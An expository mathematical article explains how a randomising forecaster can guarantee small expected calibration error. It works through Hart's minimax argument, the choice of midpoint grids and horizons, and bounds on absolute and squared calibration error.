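# Calibrated forecasts by the minimax theorem: building a reply with small squared calibration error

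## What calibration requires, and why the forecaster must randomise

Calibration is a standard for judging probability forecasts. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70%, one day's weather cannot prove her wrong, but a long record can. If she has said 70% on fifty days, it should have rained on about thirty-five of them. She is calibrated if, for every probability she uses, the frequency of rain is close to that probability. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote a failure from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of pundits, in which optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance but only 15% of those scenarios came about.

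Calibrated forecasts are useful because a listener can take the numbers at face value. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine a traveller who hears the local forecast in an unfamiliar city. If the forecaster is calibrated, the traveller can apply a rule, such as taking an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 70%, without studying what "70%" has meant in that city.

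In the 1990s the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in advance, even if she knows nothing about the weather, provided she chooses her forecasts partly at random. The shortest proof uses the minimax theorem of game theory, which implies that if she has a good reply to each opponent, she has a single strategy that works against all of them.

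### The daily game

The theory treats forecasting as a game between two players over T days. On day t the forecaster chooses a probability of rain, c_t, and Nature, the conventional name for whatever determines the weather, chooses the outcome a_t, 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Both players know all earlier forecasts and outcomes, but neither sees the other's move for that day before choosing their own.

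Nothing else restricts Nature. The weather may be fixed in advance, generated by a random process, or chosen by an opponent who studies the record and wants the forecaster to fail. Foster and Hart let this opponent know the forecaster's entire procedure. If the forecaster draws today's forecast at random, the opponent may know the probability of each possible forecast, but not which one was drawn.

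The forecaster picks from a finite list D of allowed forecasts, such as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so that forecasts repeat. As Foster and Vohra point out, the intuitive definition of calibration is meaningless if no forecast recurs. Someone who says 70%, then 69.9%, then 70.1% has used each number once, and the frequency of rain on a single day is either 0 or 1. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would therefore look badly wrong.

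### Bins, gaps and two measures of error

All the days on which the forecaster announced a particular number d form the bin of d. Write n(d) for the number of days in the bin and ā(d) for the frequency of rain on them. The gap G(d) is the number of rainy days in the bin minus the number predicted:

G(d) = Σ (a_t − d) over the days in the bin = n(d) × (ā(d) − d)

A positive gap means that it rained more often than the forecasts implied. The absolute calibration error K_T is the average, over all T days, of the distance between each forecast and the frequency of rain in its bin. The squared calibration error Q_T averages the squares of the same distances. In both formulas the sum runs over the bins that contain at least one day:

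K_T = (1/T) Σ |G(d)| = Σ (n(d)/T) × |ā(d) − d|

Q_T = (1/T) Σ G(d)²/n(d) = Σ (n(d)/T) × (ā(d) − d)²

In one 20-day record, the forecaster gave a 0.3 chance of rain on ten days, four of which were rainy, and a 0.7 chance on the other ten, six of which were rainy.

| Forecast d | Days n(d) | Rainy days | Rainy days predicted | Gap G(d) | Frequency ā(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 0.4 |
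| 0.7 | 10 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0.6 |

Here K = (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, and Q = (1/10 + 1/10)/20 = 0.01. The forecasts correctly implied ten rainy days in total. K and Q are still positive because both remove the signs of the gaps before adding them, so an excess of rain in one bin cannot offset a shortage in another.

Computer scientists usually state results for the cumulative error, which is T times K_T or T times Q_T. In the example, the cumulative errors are 2 and 0.2. Hart (2023), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, derives a guarantee for K_T of the order of T^(−1/3), which is T^(2/3) in cumulative form. So the cumulative error can grow without limit while the forecasts become better calibrated, as long as it grows more slowly than T.

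The two measures are tied together by a pair of inequalities:

K_T² ≤ Q_T ≤ K_T

To prove the two inequalities, write w(d) = n(d)/T for the share of days in each bin and e(d) = |ā(d) − d| for the distance. The shares add up to 1, so K is the weighted average of the distances and Q is the weighted average of their squares. Each distance lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than itself, which gives Q ≤ K. The weighted average of (e(d) − K)² expands to Q − 2K² + K² = Q − K². An average of squares cannot be negative, so K² ≤ Q.

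In the 20-day example both bins are off by 0.1, and Q equals K² exactly. If the forecaster had been exactly right in one bin and off by 0.2 in the other, K would still be 0.1 but Q would have doubled to 0.02, because squaring gives more weight to larger errors. The inequalities mean that K and Q go to zero together. If Q is at most 0.01, then K is at most 0.1, but a bound of 0.1 on K guarantees only that Q is at most 0.1. If the forecaster randomises, the expected values satisfy the same relation, E[K]² ≤ E[Q] ≤ E[K], because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares.

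### How Nature defeats a deterministic forecaster

If the forecaster does not randomise, the record up to yesterday determines today's forecast. An opponent who knows her rule can then compute the forecast before choosing the weather, even without seeing it, and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half.

Every day in a bin with d below one half is now wet, so the frequency of rain there is 1 and differs from the forecast by 1 − d, which is more than one half. Every day in a bin with d at or above one half is dry, so the frequency is 0 and the difference is d, which is at least one half. So K_T is at least 1/2 and Q_T at least 1/4, however long the game lasts and whatever deterministic rule the forecaster uses. A forecaster who says 50% every day never has a K_T above 1/2, so no deterministic rule does better than that in the worst case.

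Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, observes that this defeat is odd. If a computer can run the forecaster's rule, a computer can also generate the sequence of wet and dry days that defeats it, and another program could predict that sequence perfectly. So although every deterministic rule has a sequence that defeats it, no single sequence defeats them all.

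The argument grew out of a puzzle about Bayesian forecasters. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid considered a coherent forecaster, one whose forecasts all follow from a single probability distribution over everything he might observe. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must give probability one to his own calibration in the long run. The forecaster must keep this belief however bad his record is, which Dawid took as a reason to doubt that rationality always requires coherence. The conflict would disappear if some distribution were calibrated no matter what happened, but Dawid thought its existence "doubtful, although not impossible".

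Oakes (1985) settled the matter in a one-page paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. His Nature is random and makes the true chance of rain differ from the forecast. When the forecast is 0.2, for example, it rains with probability 0.7. The frequency of rain on days with that forecast then approaches 0.7, so the forecaster is miscalibrated. A simpler rule, under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half, is often named after both Oakes and Dawid. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, presents it as Oakes's example, while Vovk credits it to Dawid in 1985, the year Dawid published a comment on Oakes's paper. The rule does not appear in Dawid's 1982 paper.

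### What randomising makes possible

Nature cannot use this strategy if the forecaster randomises, because it must choose rain or no rain before it sees the forecast. Nature may know that the forecaster will say 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability, but it does not know which, so it cannot make every forecast wrong in the chosen direction.

A forecaster who randomises must also adjust the odds in response to the record. If it rains every day, a forecaster who keeps choosing between 0.3 and 0.5 with equal odds ends with a K_T of about 0.6, which is worse than saying 50% throughout. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that for every positive number ε there is a randomised forecasting procedure whose expected calibration error falls below ε once the game is long enough. The guarantee holds however Nature chooses the weather, even in response to all past forecasts and outcomes,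 and the number of days needed does not depend on those choices.

The theorem guarantees an error below any chosen ε, but not an error of zero, which no fixed list of forecasts can guarantee. V'yugin adapts the threshold rule to a forecaster who randomises: Nature makes the day dry if the forecaster is more likely than not to announce a number above one half, and wet otherwise. If neighbouring forecasts on the list are a distance Δ apart, this strategy prevents K_T from settling below Δ/4. A forecaster who wants a smaller error therefore needs a finer list. But a finer list spreads the same number of days over more bins, so each bin takes longer to collect enough days for its frequency of rain to be informative.

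By Hart's account, editors repeatedly turned Foster and Vohra's paper down without having it refereed, because they thought such a theorem had to be false. Foster and Vohra had a technical report ready in 1991, but the paper did not appear in *Biometrika* until 1998.

An editor might understandably have balked at Foster and Vohra's theorem. Oakes had shown that no coherent forecaster could be calibrated against every possible sequence. Foster and Vohra's result differs only because their forecaster randomises, but a hasty reader could miss this and think the two theorems contradict each other. The theorem also seems to make expertise worthless. A forecaster who knew how Nature chooses could be calibrated by announcing the true probability each day, and Foster and Vohra promised the same calibration to a forecaster who knows nothing.

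### Why a calibrated forecaster may know nothing

Calibration is a weak requirement, which removes much of the paradox. Dawid had already noted that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated without being any good at forecasting. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which wet and dry days alternate. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. After any even number of days, both have zero calibration error, although only the first has predicted which days would be wet.

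The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, does tell them apart. It is the average squared distance between each forecast and that day's outcome:

B_T = (1/T) Σ (a_t − c_t)² over all T days

The first forecaster scores 0 and the second 1/4, and lower is better. The relation to calibration comes from splitting each day's error in two. For a day in the bin of d,

a_t − d = (a_t − ā(d)) + (ā(d) − d)

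Square both sides and add up over the bin. The cross term vanishes, because the deviations of the outcomes from their own average sum to zero. What remains is the spread of the outcomes around the bin's frequency of rain, plus n(d) × (ā(d) − d)². Adding up all the bins and dividing by T gives

B_T = R_T + Q_T, where R_T = Σ (n(d)/T) × ā(d) × (1 − ā(d))

The new term R_T is the refinement score, the average variance of the weather within the bins. It is low when the forecaster has grouped similar days, so that each bin is nearly all wet or nearly all dry. The numbers she attaches to the bins affect only Q_T.

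| Forecast before wet days | Forecast before dry days | Calibration Q | Refinement R | Brier score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The forecaster in the middle row is far more useful than the calibrated one below her, though she is miscalibrated. She sorts the days perfectly, but her probabilities are not extreme enough, which anyone who has her record could correct. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone.

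In the earlier 20-day record, the refinement score is 0.24 and the calibration error is 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.25. The forecaster would also have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every day. Distinguishing between her two kinds of day, which did differ slightly, lowered her score by 0.01, but her exaggerated labels raised it by the same amount. With the labels 0.4 and 0.6, she would have scored 0.24.

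Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, trace the split to Sanders (1963), Murphy (1972), and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), and extend it to every proper scoring rule. A scoring rule penalises forecasts, and it is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability minimises the average penalty by announcing that probability. They also show that the calibration part of any bounded proper rule is at most a constant times the square root of Q_T. A procedure that drives Q_T to zero therefore also drives the calibration part of every bounded proper rule to zero.

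No procedure can offer a comparable guarantee for refinement. If a fair coin decides the weather each day, the variance within any well-filled bin is close to 1/4 whatever the forecaster does, and her expected Brier score is at least 1/4. She can lower R_T only if the weather has a pattern and she finds it.

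## Setting up a finite game: the horizon, the score and the interval midpoints

Sergiu Hart found the minimax proof in 1995. Foster and Vohra included it in their 1998 paper as "An Argument of Sergiu Hart", and Hart circulated his own formal version only in 2018. The proof uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which applies to two players with opposed interests who each have finitely many plans. To use the theorem, we must show that the forecaster has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies, including the randomised ones.

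The minimax theorem can fail when the players have infinitely many plans. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. A player who knows how her opponent picks, even if he picks at random, can name a number so large that she almost certainly wins. He could do the same if he knew how she picks, so no way of picking is safe against every opponent. The forecaster therefore has to make her game finite before she can use the theorem.

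### Days, payoff and memory

The game lasts a fixed number of days, T, which both players know. In a game without end, a plan would need instructions for infinitely many possible histories, and there would be infinitely many plans. The forecaster also uses T to decide how many forecasts she can have on her list. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) also starts by fixing T and a finite set of predictions.

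The payoff is the calibration error of the completed record, which Nature tries to maximize and the forecaster tries to minimize. It must be computed from the whole record, because a single day's contribution depends on what is already in the bin. Suppose the forecaster has said 0.25 on three days and all three were dry, so the gap is −0.75. If she says 0.25 again and it rains, the gap closes to zero. If that wet day had been the first in the bin, the gap would have gone from zero to +0.75. The minimax theorem allows such a payoff, because it requires only one number for each pair of complete plans. The players must agree in advance whether that number is K_T or Q_T, because the best strategy for one measure may not be the best for the other.

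Both players also remember every earlier forecast and outcome. A forecaster who knows Nature's strategy can use this history to work out today's chance of rain. She needs her past forecasts as well as the past weather, because Nature may be reacting to those forecasts. Memory is also needed to turn the lottery over complete plans that the minimax theorem gives into daily choices. The mathematician Harold Kuhn showed that a player who forgets nothing can replace such a lottery with separate random choices each day.

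### Why midpoints

The forecaster still needs a finite list of forecasts. Divide [0,1] into N equal intervals and allow only their midpoints:

D = {1/(2N), 3/(2N), ..., (2N − 1)/(2N)}

With N = 10 the list is 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. Each interval has length 1/N, so every probability is within 1/(2N) of the midpoint of its interval. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.32 says 0.35, and she never has to round by more than 0.05. No shorter list achieves this, because each forecast covers a stretch of length at most 1/N, so it takes at least N forecasts to cover [0,1].

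Psychologists already measured calibration with intervals of this kind. In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, Foster (1999) describes how they ask a subject for a series of probabilities, such as her chance of winning the current hand of bridge. They sort her answers into ten bins and plot how often she won in each bin against the bin's midpoint. If she is calibrated, the points lie close to the 45-degree line. Foster allowed only the midpoints as forecasts.

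A more obvious list is 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. Rounding to the nearest member again moves a probability by at most 1/(2N), but this list has N + 1 members instead of N, because the forecasts 0 and 1 each cover only half an interval. The extra forecast adds a bin, which takes more days to fill. With midpoints, Hart guarantees an expected K_T of at most 1/N after N³ days. With the endpoint grid, the same bound needs N³ + N² days, which for N = 10 is 1,100 instead of 1,000.

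The saving is modest, and the endpoint grid has its own advantages. If it never rains, a forecaster limited to the ten midpoints can do no better than say 0.05 every day, and her K_T stays at 0.05. On the endpoint grid she could say 0 every day and have no error. Also, the share of rainy days is always between 0 and 1, so the gap at forecast 0 is never negative and the gap at forecast 1 is never positive. Foster and Hart rely on this in a procedure that uses the endpoint grid.

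### How many intervals

A coarse grid causes rounding error. If the chance of rain is 0.2 every day and N = 10, every midpoint is at least 0.05 away from the truth, so K_T cannot fall below 0.05 in the long run. A finer grid reduces this error but leaves fewer days in each bin, so the frequency of rain in a bin can be far from its probability by chance. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan et al., 2024) similarly splits the error of each forecast into a "bias" term, which compares the forecast with the conditional probability of rain, and a "variance" term, which compares that probability with the actual weather.

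With T = 1,000 days and ten intervals, the average bin holds 100 days. If the chance of rain each day is one half, the frequency of rain in that bin has a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. With 100 intervals, the average bin holds ten days and the standard deviation rises to about 0.158. Hart's bound on the expected K_T is 1/(2N) + ½√(N/T), which is the largest possible rounding error plus the standard deviation for an average bin.

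| Intervals N | Average days per bin | Rounding 1/(2N) | Noise ½√(N/T) | Bound on expected K_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 62.5 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.158 | 0.163 |

Over 1,000 days, going from 10 intervals to 100 makes the guarantee about 63% worse. The best choice for that horizon is 16 intervals, though 10 is nearly as good. With 100 intervals, a forecaster needs a million days, or more than 2,700 years, to get a guarantee of 0.01.

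The bound is smallest when N is close to the cube root of 4T, so the number of intervals should grow like T^(1/3). *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) describes the same balance for cumulative error, where rounding contributes a term of order T/N and noise one of order √(NT). The two are equal when N is about T^(1/3), which gives a total of order T^(2/3).

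Squared error leads to the same choice of N. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2025) bounds a measure that is never smaller than the cumulative squared error, using a grid with closer spacing near 0 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, rounding contributes T/N² to the bound and noise contributes N, and the two are equal at N = T^(1/3).

Much finer grids work for other measures of error. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, allow every multiple of 1/T, which gives T + 1 possible forecasts for T days. This works because a small change in the forecasts changes the error they bound only slightly. The same small change can alter K_T a lot, because even slightly different forecasts go in separate bins. With T + 1 possible forecasts, Hart's bound on K_T exceeds one half, which is worse than the guarantee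 from forecasting 50% every day.

### Ties

A probability on the border between two intervals is equally close to two midpoints. With N = 10, for instance, 0.2 is 0.05 away from both 0.15 and 0.25. The forecaster may choose either, as long as she adopts a rule before the game begins, such as always rounding up. Zhang, whose procedure also sorts probabilities into intervals, breaks ties by including the left end of each interval but not the right, except in the last interval, which includes both. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) breaks them "arbitrarily but consistently".

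With a fixed rule for ties, the history determines the forecast, as a deterministic plan requires. The rule also prevents the day's weather from affecting which bin the day falls into. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.2 every day, and someone settles the ties afterwards by counting wet days as forecasts of 0.25 and dry days as forecasts of 0.15. The first bin then contains only wet days and the second only dry days. About a fifth of the days are wet, so K_T is about 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.27. If the forecaster had used either number throughout, K_T would have been about 0.05.

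### Common errors in the set-up

If an analyst draws the interval borders after seeing the outcomes, the score reflects the analyst's choices as well as the forecasts. The analyst can separate wet days from dry ones, or merge bins whose gaps happen to cancel. A grid that depends only on past outcomes is also risky, because new forecast values may keep appearing until most bins hold a single day.

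The forecaster may switch between lists during the game if all the lists are finite and fixed beforehand. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart have her forecast after a rival announces a number, and they give her a separate list for each number the rival might announce. The combined list is finite, so the minimax theorem still applies, but each added forecast creates another bin to fill with observations.

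Scoring by interval is also a mistake if the forecaster announces numbers that are not on the grid. Suppose she says 0.62 on 50 days, of which 47 are wet, and 0.68 on another 50, of which 18 are wet. Both forecasts lie in the interval from 0.6 to 0.7, where it rained on 65 days out of 100, exactly as many as she predicted, so the interval score is zero. But the gaps of the two forecasts are +16 and −16, and K_T is 0.32. A traveller who carries an umbrella only when the forecast exceeds 65% would leave it at home on the wetter days. Foster and Hart prove that pooling forecasts in this way can never raise the score, so a small K_T implies a small interval score, but K_T can be large even when the interval score is zero. The problem disappears if the forecaster announces the interval's midpoint.

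The forecaster must fix the horizon T in advance. Without T she cannot choose N sensibly, and a guarantee for a 1,000-day game covers the record on day 1,000 but not on day 500. The traditional remedy, as Foster and Hart note, is to restart the procedure at suitable times with new parameters. She could play games of 1, 4, 9, 16 and more days, using finer grids as the games get longer. When she combines the records, gaps in the same bin may cancel but cannot add up to more than the sum of their sizes, so the cumulative absolute error of the whole record is at most the sum of the errors of the separate games. The unfinished game makes up a shrinking share of the record. For example, the first 30 games last 9,455 days, and the next one lasts 961. Her expected K_T therefore goes to zero even if she never learns when the forecasting will end.

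### Counting the plans

A deterministic plan for the forecaster specifies a forecast for every situation she might face. It only needs to refer to past outcomes, because she can work out her own past forecasts from the plan and the weather. On day t there are 2^(t−1) possible sequences of past outcomes. Over the whole game that makes 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 situations, with N possible forecasts in each, so the number of plans is

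N^(2^T − 1)

For N = 2 and T = 2, the forecaster faces three situations: the first day, the second day after rain, and the second day after a dry day. The forecaster chooses 0.25 or 0.75 in each, which gives 2³ = 8 plans. Nature also has eight plans, since it chooses the first day's weather and then the second day's weather after each of the two possible forecasts. The game fits into a table with eight rows and eight columns.

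To fill in one cell, suppose the forecaster plans to say 0.25 on the first day, then 0.75 if that day was wet and 0.25 if it was dry. Nature plans to make the first day wet, and the second day dry if the first forecast was 0.25 and wet if it was 0.75. The forecasts are then 0.25 on a wet day and 0.75 on a dry day. The gaps are +0.75 and −0.75, so the entry for K_T is 0.75.

The table soon becomes too large to write down. With ten forecasts and ten days, the forecaster has 10^1023 plans, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. For the 1,000-day game with ten midpoints, the number of plans is a power of ten whose exponent has 302 digits. Qiao and Zheng call the number of plans in their version of the game "doubly exponential" in T, and point out that turning the minimax proof into an algorithm would mean solving a game of that size. The theorem still applies because it only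 requires the table to be finite.

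## Replying to a known opponent: rounding the probability and bounding the squared error

The table of plans is far too large to search, but the forecaster doesn't need to search it if Nature must reveal its strategy before the game begins. She still cannot be sure of the weather, because the strategy may leave some choices to chance. But each day she can work out the probability of rain from the strategy and the record so far, then announce the nearest midpoint on her list. Hart's guarantee that the expected K_T is at most 1/N after N³ days rests on this reply. Her expected Q_T is smaller, of order 1/N² up to a logarithmic factor.

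The rule that assigns such a reply to each of Nature's strategies is the reply map that the minimax theorem requires.

### Working out the chance of rain

A mixed strategy for Nature is a lottery over complete plans. Before each day, the forecaster strikes out every plan that would have produced different weather on some earlier day, given the forecasts she made. The conditional probability p_t is then the share of the remaining probability that belongs to plans with rain on day t:

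p_t = (probability of the surviving plans that make day t wet) / (probability of all surviving plans)

Her forecast c_t is the midpoint nearest to p_t, and she settles ties by the rule she adopted before the game. The formula is undefined for records that cannot arise under Nature's strategy, but she can assign any forecast to them because she will never face them.

In practice, a strategy usually has a shorter description than a list of plans. Suppose Nature tosses a fair coin before the game to choose between two climates. In the wet climate it rains each day with probability 0.8, and in the dry one with probability 0.2. The forecaster knows this strategy but does not see the result of the toss. Using ten midpoints and rounding ties up, she forecasts as follows.

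| Record so far | Probability of the wet climate | p_t | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Wet | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Wet, wet | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.75 |
| Wet, dry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

After one wet day, for example, the wet climate has probability 0.8, so the chance of rain on day 2 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Nature may also react to the forecasts. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.73 on the day after a forecast below one half, and 0.22 on the day after any other forecast. The forecaster says 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so her forecasts alternate and are always within 0.03 of the true chance. She can do this because Nature can react only to forecasts she has already made. If the chance of rain depended in the same way on today's forecast, no forecast would be accurate, because any number below one half would make the chance 0.73 and any other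 number would make it 0.22.

The reply is deterministic, even though every deterministic rule loses badly to some opponent. That opponent has to know the rule in advance, whereas here the forecaster chooses her rule after seeing Nature's strategy. For instance, if Nature uses the threshold rule that defeats some computer program, the forecaster can run the program herself to work out the weather, then say 0.95 before each wet day and 0.05 before each dry one.

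The forecaster would not gain by randomising either. The expected error of a lottery over plans is the average of the expected errors of the plans in it, so at least one of those plans has an expected error no larger than the lottery's. Hart notes that a deterministic reply is therefore always enough when Nature's strategy is known.

### Rounding and noise

Even with the right probabilities, the forecaster still faces rounding error and noise. To separate the two, write each day's contribution to the gap of d as

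a_t − d = (p_t − d) + (a_t − p_t)

and add up over the days in the bin:

G(d) = S(d) + M(d), where S(d) = Σ (p_t − d) and M(d) = Σ (a_t − p_t)

S(d) is the part of the gap due to rounding. M(d) is the part due to noise, which is the number of rainy days in the bin minus the number expected from the true probabilities.

If the chance of rain is 0.32 every day for 1,000 days, the forecaster with ten midpoints forecasts 0.35 each time. Each day adds −0.03 to the rounding part, which reaches −30 after 1,000 days. The noise part has mean zero and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.32 × 0.68), or about 15 days, so the final gap is likely to be between −45 and −15.

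Every p_t is within 1/(2N) of the forecast, so the rounding part S(d) is at most n(d)/(2N) in absolute value. The bins together contain T days, so these absolute values sum to at most T/(2N), and rounding contributes at most 1/(2N) to K_T. This bound holds for every possible record, not just on average.

The noise needs more care, because Nature can let the chance of rain depend on everything that has happened. Write Z_t = a_t − p_t for the surprise on day t. Given the history, it equals 1 − p_t with probability p_t and −p_t with probability 1 − p_t. Its expected value is therefore

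p_t(1 − p_t) − (1 − p_t)p_t = 0

and its expected square is p_t(1 − p_t), which is never more than 1/4.

Squaring M(d) gives the squares of the daily surprises in the bin, plus cross terms of the form 2 Z_s Z_t for each pair of days s and t. Let s be the earlier day. Before the weather of day t, the forecaster already knows Z_s. She also knows whether she is about to announce d, because the history determines her forecast. The only unknown in the product is Z_t, which has expected value zero after every history. So the expected value of each cross term is zero, and only the squares remain:

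E[M(d)²] ≤ (1/4) E[n(d)]

Hart credits this inequality to Benjy Weiss. It resembles the textbook formula for the variance of a sum of independent coin tosses, but it does not require independence. In the example with two climates, a wet day makes the next one more likely to be wet. But p_t already accounts for this, so the difference between the day's outcome and p_t has an expected value of zero given the past, like a fair bet. The forecaster decides before each bet whether to record it under d. Even if she bases that decision on all the past results, the total under d still has an expected value of zero.

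The proof would fail if she could sort the days after seeing the weather, which is why she needs a fixed rule for ties.

### The bound on absolute error

K_T depends on the size of the noise, not its square. The average size of a random quantity is never more than the square root of its average square, so

E|M(d)| ≤ (1/2) √E[n(d)]

We now add up the square roots over the N bins. The expected numbers of days in the bins add up to T, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their square roots is largest when every bin has T/N days. The sum is therefore at most N × √(T/N) = √(NT), and noise is worst when Nature spreads the days evenly. For example, with ten bins and 1,000 days, equal bins give 10 × √100 = 100, while a single bin with all the days gives √1,000, or about 32.

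Dividing by T and adding the rounding error gives the bound on expected error:

E[K_T] ≤ 1/(2N) + (1/2)√(N/T)

When T = N³, the noise term is also 1/(2N) and the total is 1/N. The noise term shrinks as T grows, so the bound of 1/N holds for all T ≥ N³.

Hart also gives a cruder version without the last step. This version allows each bin to contain all T days, even though the bins share them, so the noise bound becomes N/(2√T). The forecaster then needs N⁴ days for the same guarantee, which is 10,000 days instead of 1,000 when N = 10.

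A more careful calculation improves the constant. The proof used 1/4 as the variance of each day's weather, but that is correct only when the chance of rain is one half. On days when the forecaster says 0.05, the chance of rain is at most 0.1 and the variance at most 0.09. If p is spread evenly over [0,1], p(1 − p) averages 1/6, which is two thirds of 1/4. Hart takes the largest possible variance in each bin, adds these up, and finds that an expected K_T of 1/N is guaranteed once

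T ≥ (2/3)N³ + N² − (2/3)N

For N = 10 this is 760 days, and for N = 100 it is 676,600. As N grows, the requirement approaches two thirds of N³.

If the forecaster simply rounds, no refinement of the proof can replace N³ by a lower power of N. Hart considers a Nature that draws each day's chance of rain at random from [0,1], so each of the N forecasts comes up on about T/N days. Over those days, the frequency of rain typically differs from its probability by something of order √(N/T). Getting this difference down to 1/N takes about N² days for each forecast, or N³ days in all.

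The constant in the guarantee is larger than this example needs, because p_t is as often above the midpoint of each bin as below it, so the rounding errors within the bin largely cancel. For N = 10 and T = 1,000, the expected K_T is about 0.03, less than a third of the guaranteed 0.10. But if the chance of rain is 0.2 every day, the rounding error alone is half of the guaranteed bound.

### A direct bound on squared error

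Because Q_T ≤ K_T, the rounding reply also has a small squared error. In an appendix to *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart use this argument for a game with squared error as the payoff, without trying to optimise the bound. With N = T^(1/3), the argument gives an expected Q_T of at most 1/N and a cumulative squared error of at most T^(2/3).

This is a large overestimate, because Q_T can be as small as K_T². If the absolute error is around 1/N, we would expect the squared error to be around 1/N², and a direct calculation confirms this up to a logarithmic factor. The calculation is not in Hart's paper, but it uses only ideas from his proof.

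Start again from G(d) = S(d) + M(d). For any two numbers, (x + y)² is at most 2x² + 2y², because the difference between the two sides is (x − y)². Hence

G(d)²/n(d) ≤ 2S(d)²/n(d) + 2M(d)²/n(d)

The size of S(d) is at most n(d)/(2N), so the rounding term is at most n(d)/(2N²). The rounding terms, summed over the bins and divided by T, contribute at most 1/(2N²) to Q_T.

In the noise term, M(d)²/n(d) can have an expected value above 1/4, even though the expected value of M(d)² is at most a quarter of the expected number of days. The bound of 1/4 would hold if n(d) were fixed, but n(d) is random, and Nature can influence it by changing the chance of rain so that the forecaster leaves the bin. Nature can raise the average by doing this when the noise is large. For example, suppose the chance of rain is one half on the first two days in a bin. With probability one half, the two days have the same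 weather, so M(d) is +1 or −1 and M(d)²/n(d) is 1/2. Nature then makes sure that the forecaster never returns to the bin. If the two days differ, M(d) is zero, and Nature allows two more days with the same chance of rain before moving on. After these four days, M(d)²/n(d) is 1/4 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 1/8. The overall expected value is (1/2)(1/2) + (1/2)(1/8) = 5/16.

The difficulty does not arise in the proof for absolute error, which never divides the noise by n(d). For squared error, the way round it is to follow M²/n from one visit to the next. Suppose the forecaster is about to use a bin for the k-th time, and that its noise part is currently m. The history has already fixed her forecast, so she knows that this bin will receive the day. After the visit the noise part is m + Z_t. Since Z_t has expected value zero, the expected value of the new ratio is

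(m² + p_t(1 − p_t))/k

The old ratio was m²/(k − 1), which is at least m²/k, so the ratio's expected increase is at most p_t(1 − p_t)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). On the first visit there is no old ratio, and the new one has expected value at most 1/4, which is the same bound with k = 1.

These increases add up to a harmonic sum. A bin with n days contributes at most

(1/4)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) ≤ (1/4)(1 + ln n)

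where ln is the natural logarithm. Nature can still decide when to abandon the bin, but the bound on each increase holds after every history, so it also holds on average over whatever number of visits Nature brings about.

The last step is to add up 1 + ln n(d) over the bins in use. Because the logarithm is concave, this sum is largest when the bins all contain the same number of days. If m bins are in use, the sum is at most m(1 + ln(T/m)), which grows with m as long as m is no larger than T. There are at most N bins, so the sum is at most N(1 + ln(T/N)) when T is at least N. Foster and Hart use the same harmonic sum and concavity argument to compare a bin's final variance with an estimate that they update day by day.

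Multiply by 1/4 from the harmonic sum and by the factor 2 from the split, and divide by T. Together with the rounding term, this gives

E[Q_T] ≤ 1/(2N²) + (N/(2T))(1 + ln(T/N)) for T ≥ N

When T = N³, the right-hand side simplifies to (1 + ln N)/N². The cumulative squared error is then at most N(1 + ln N), which is T^(1/3) times a logarithmic factor, instead of the T^(2/3) that follows from Q_T ≤ K_T.

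| Midpoints N | Days T | Bound on E[K_T] | Direct bound on E[Q_T] | Cumulative squared error, using Q_T ≤ K_T | Cumulative squared error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 100 | 33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.00056 | 10,000 | 560 |

The direct bound is about a third of the bound derived from the absolute error in the game of 1,000 days, and about an eighteenth in the game of a million days. For short games, the logarithm removes much of the advantage. With N = 10 and T = 1,000, rounding contributes 0.005 to the bound and noise contributes 0.028, of which 0.023 comes from the logarithm.

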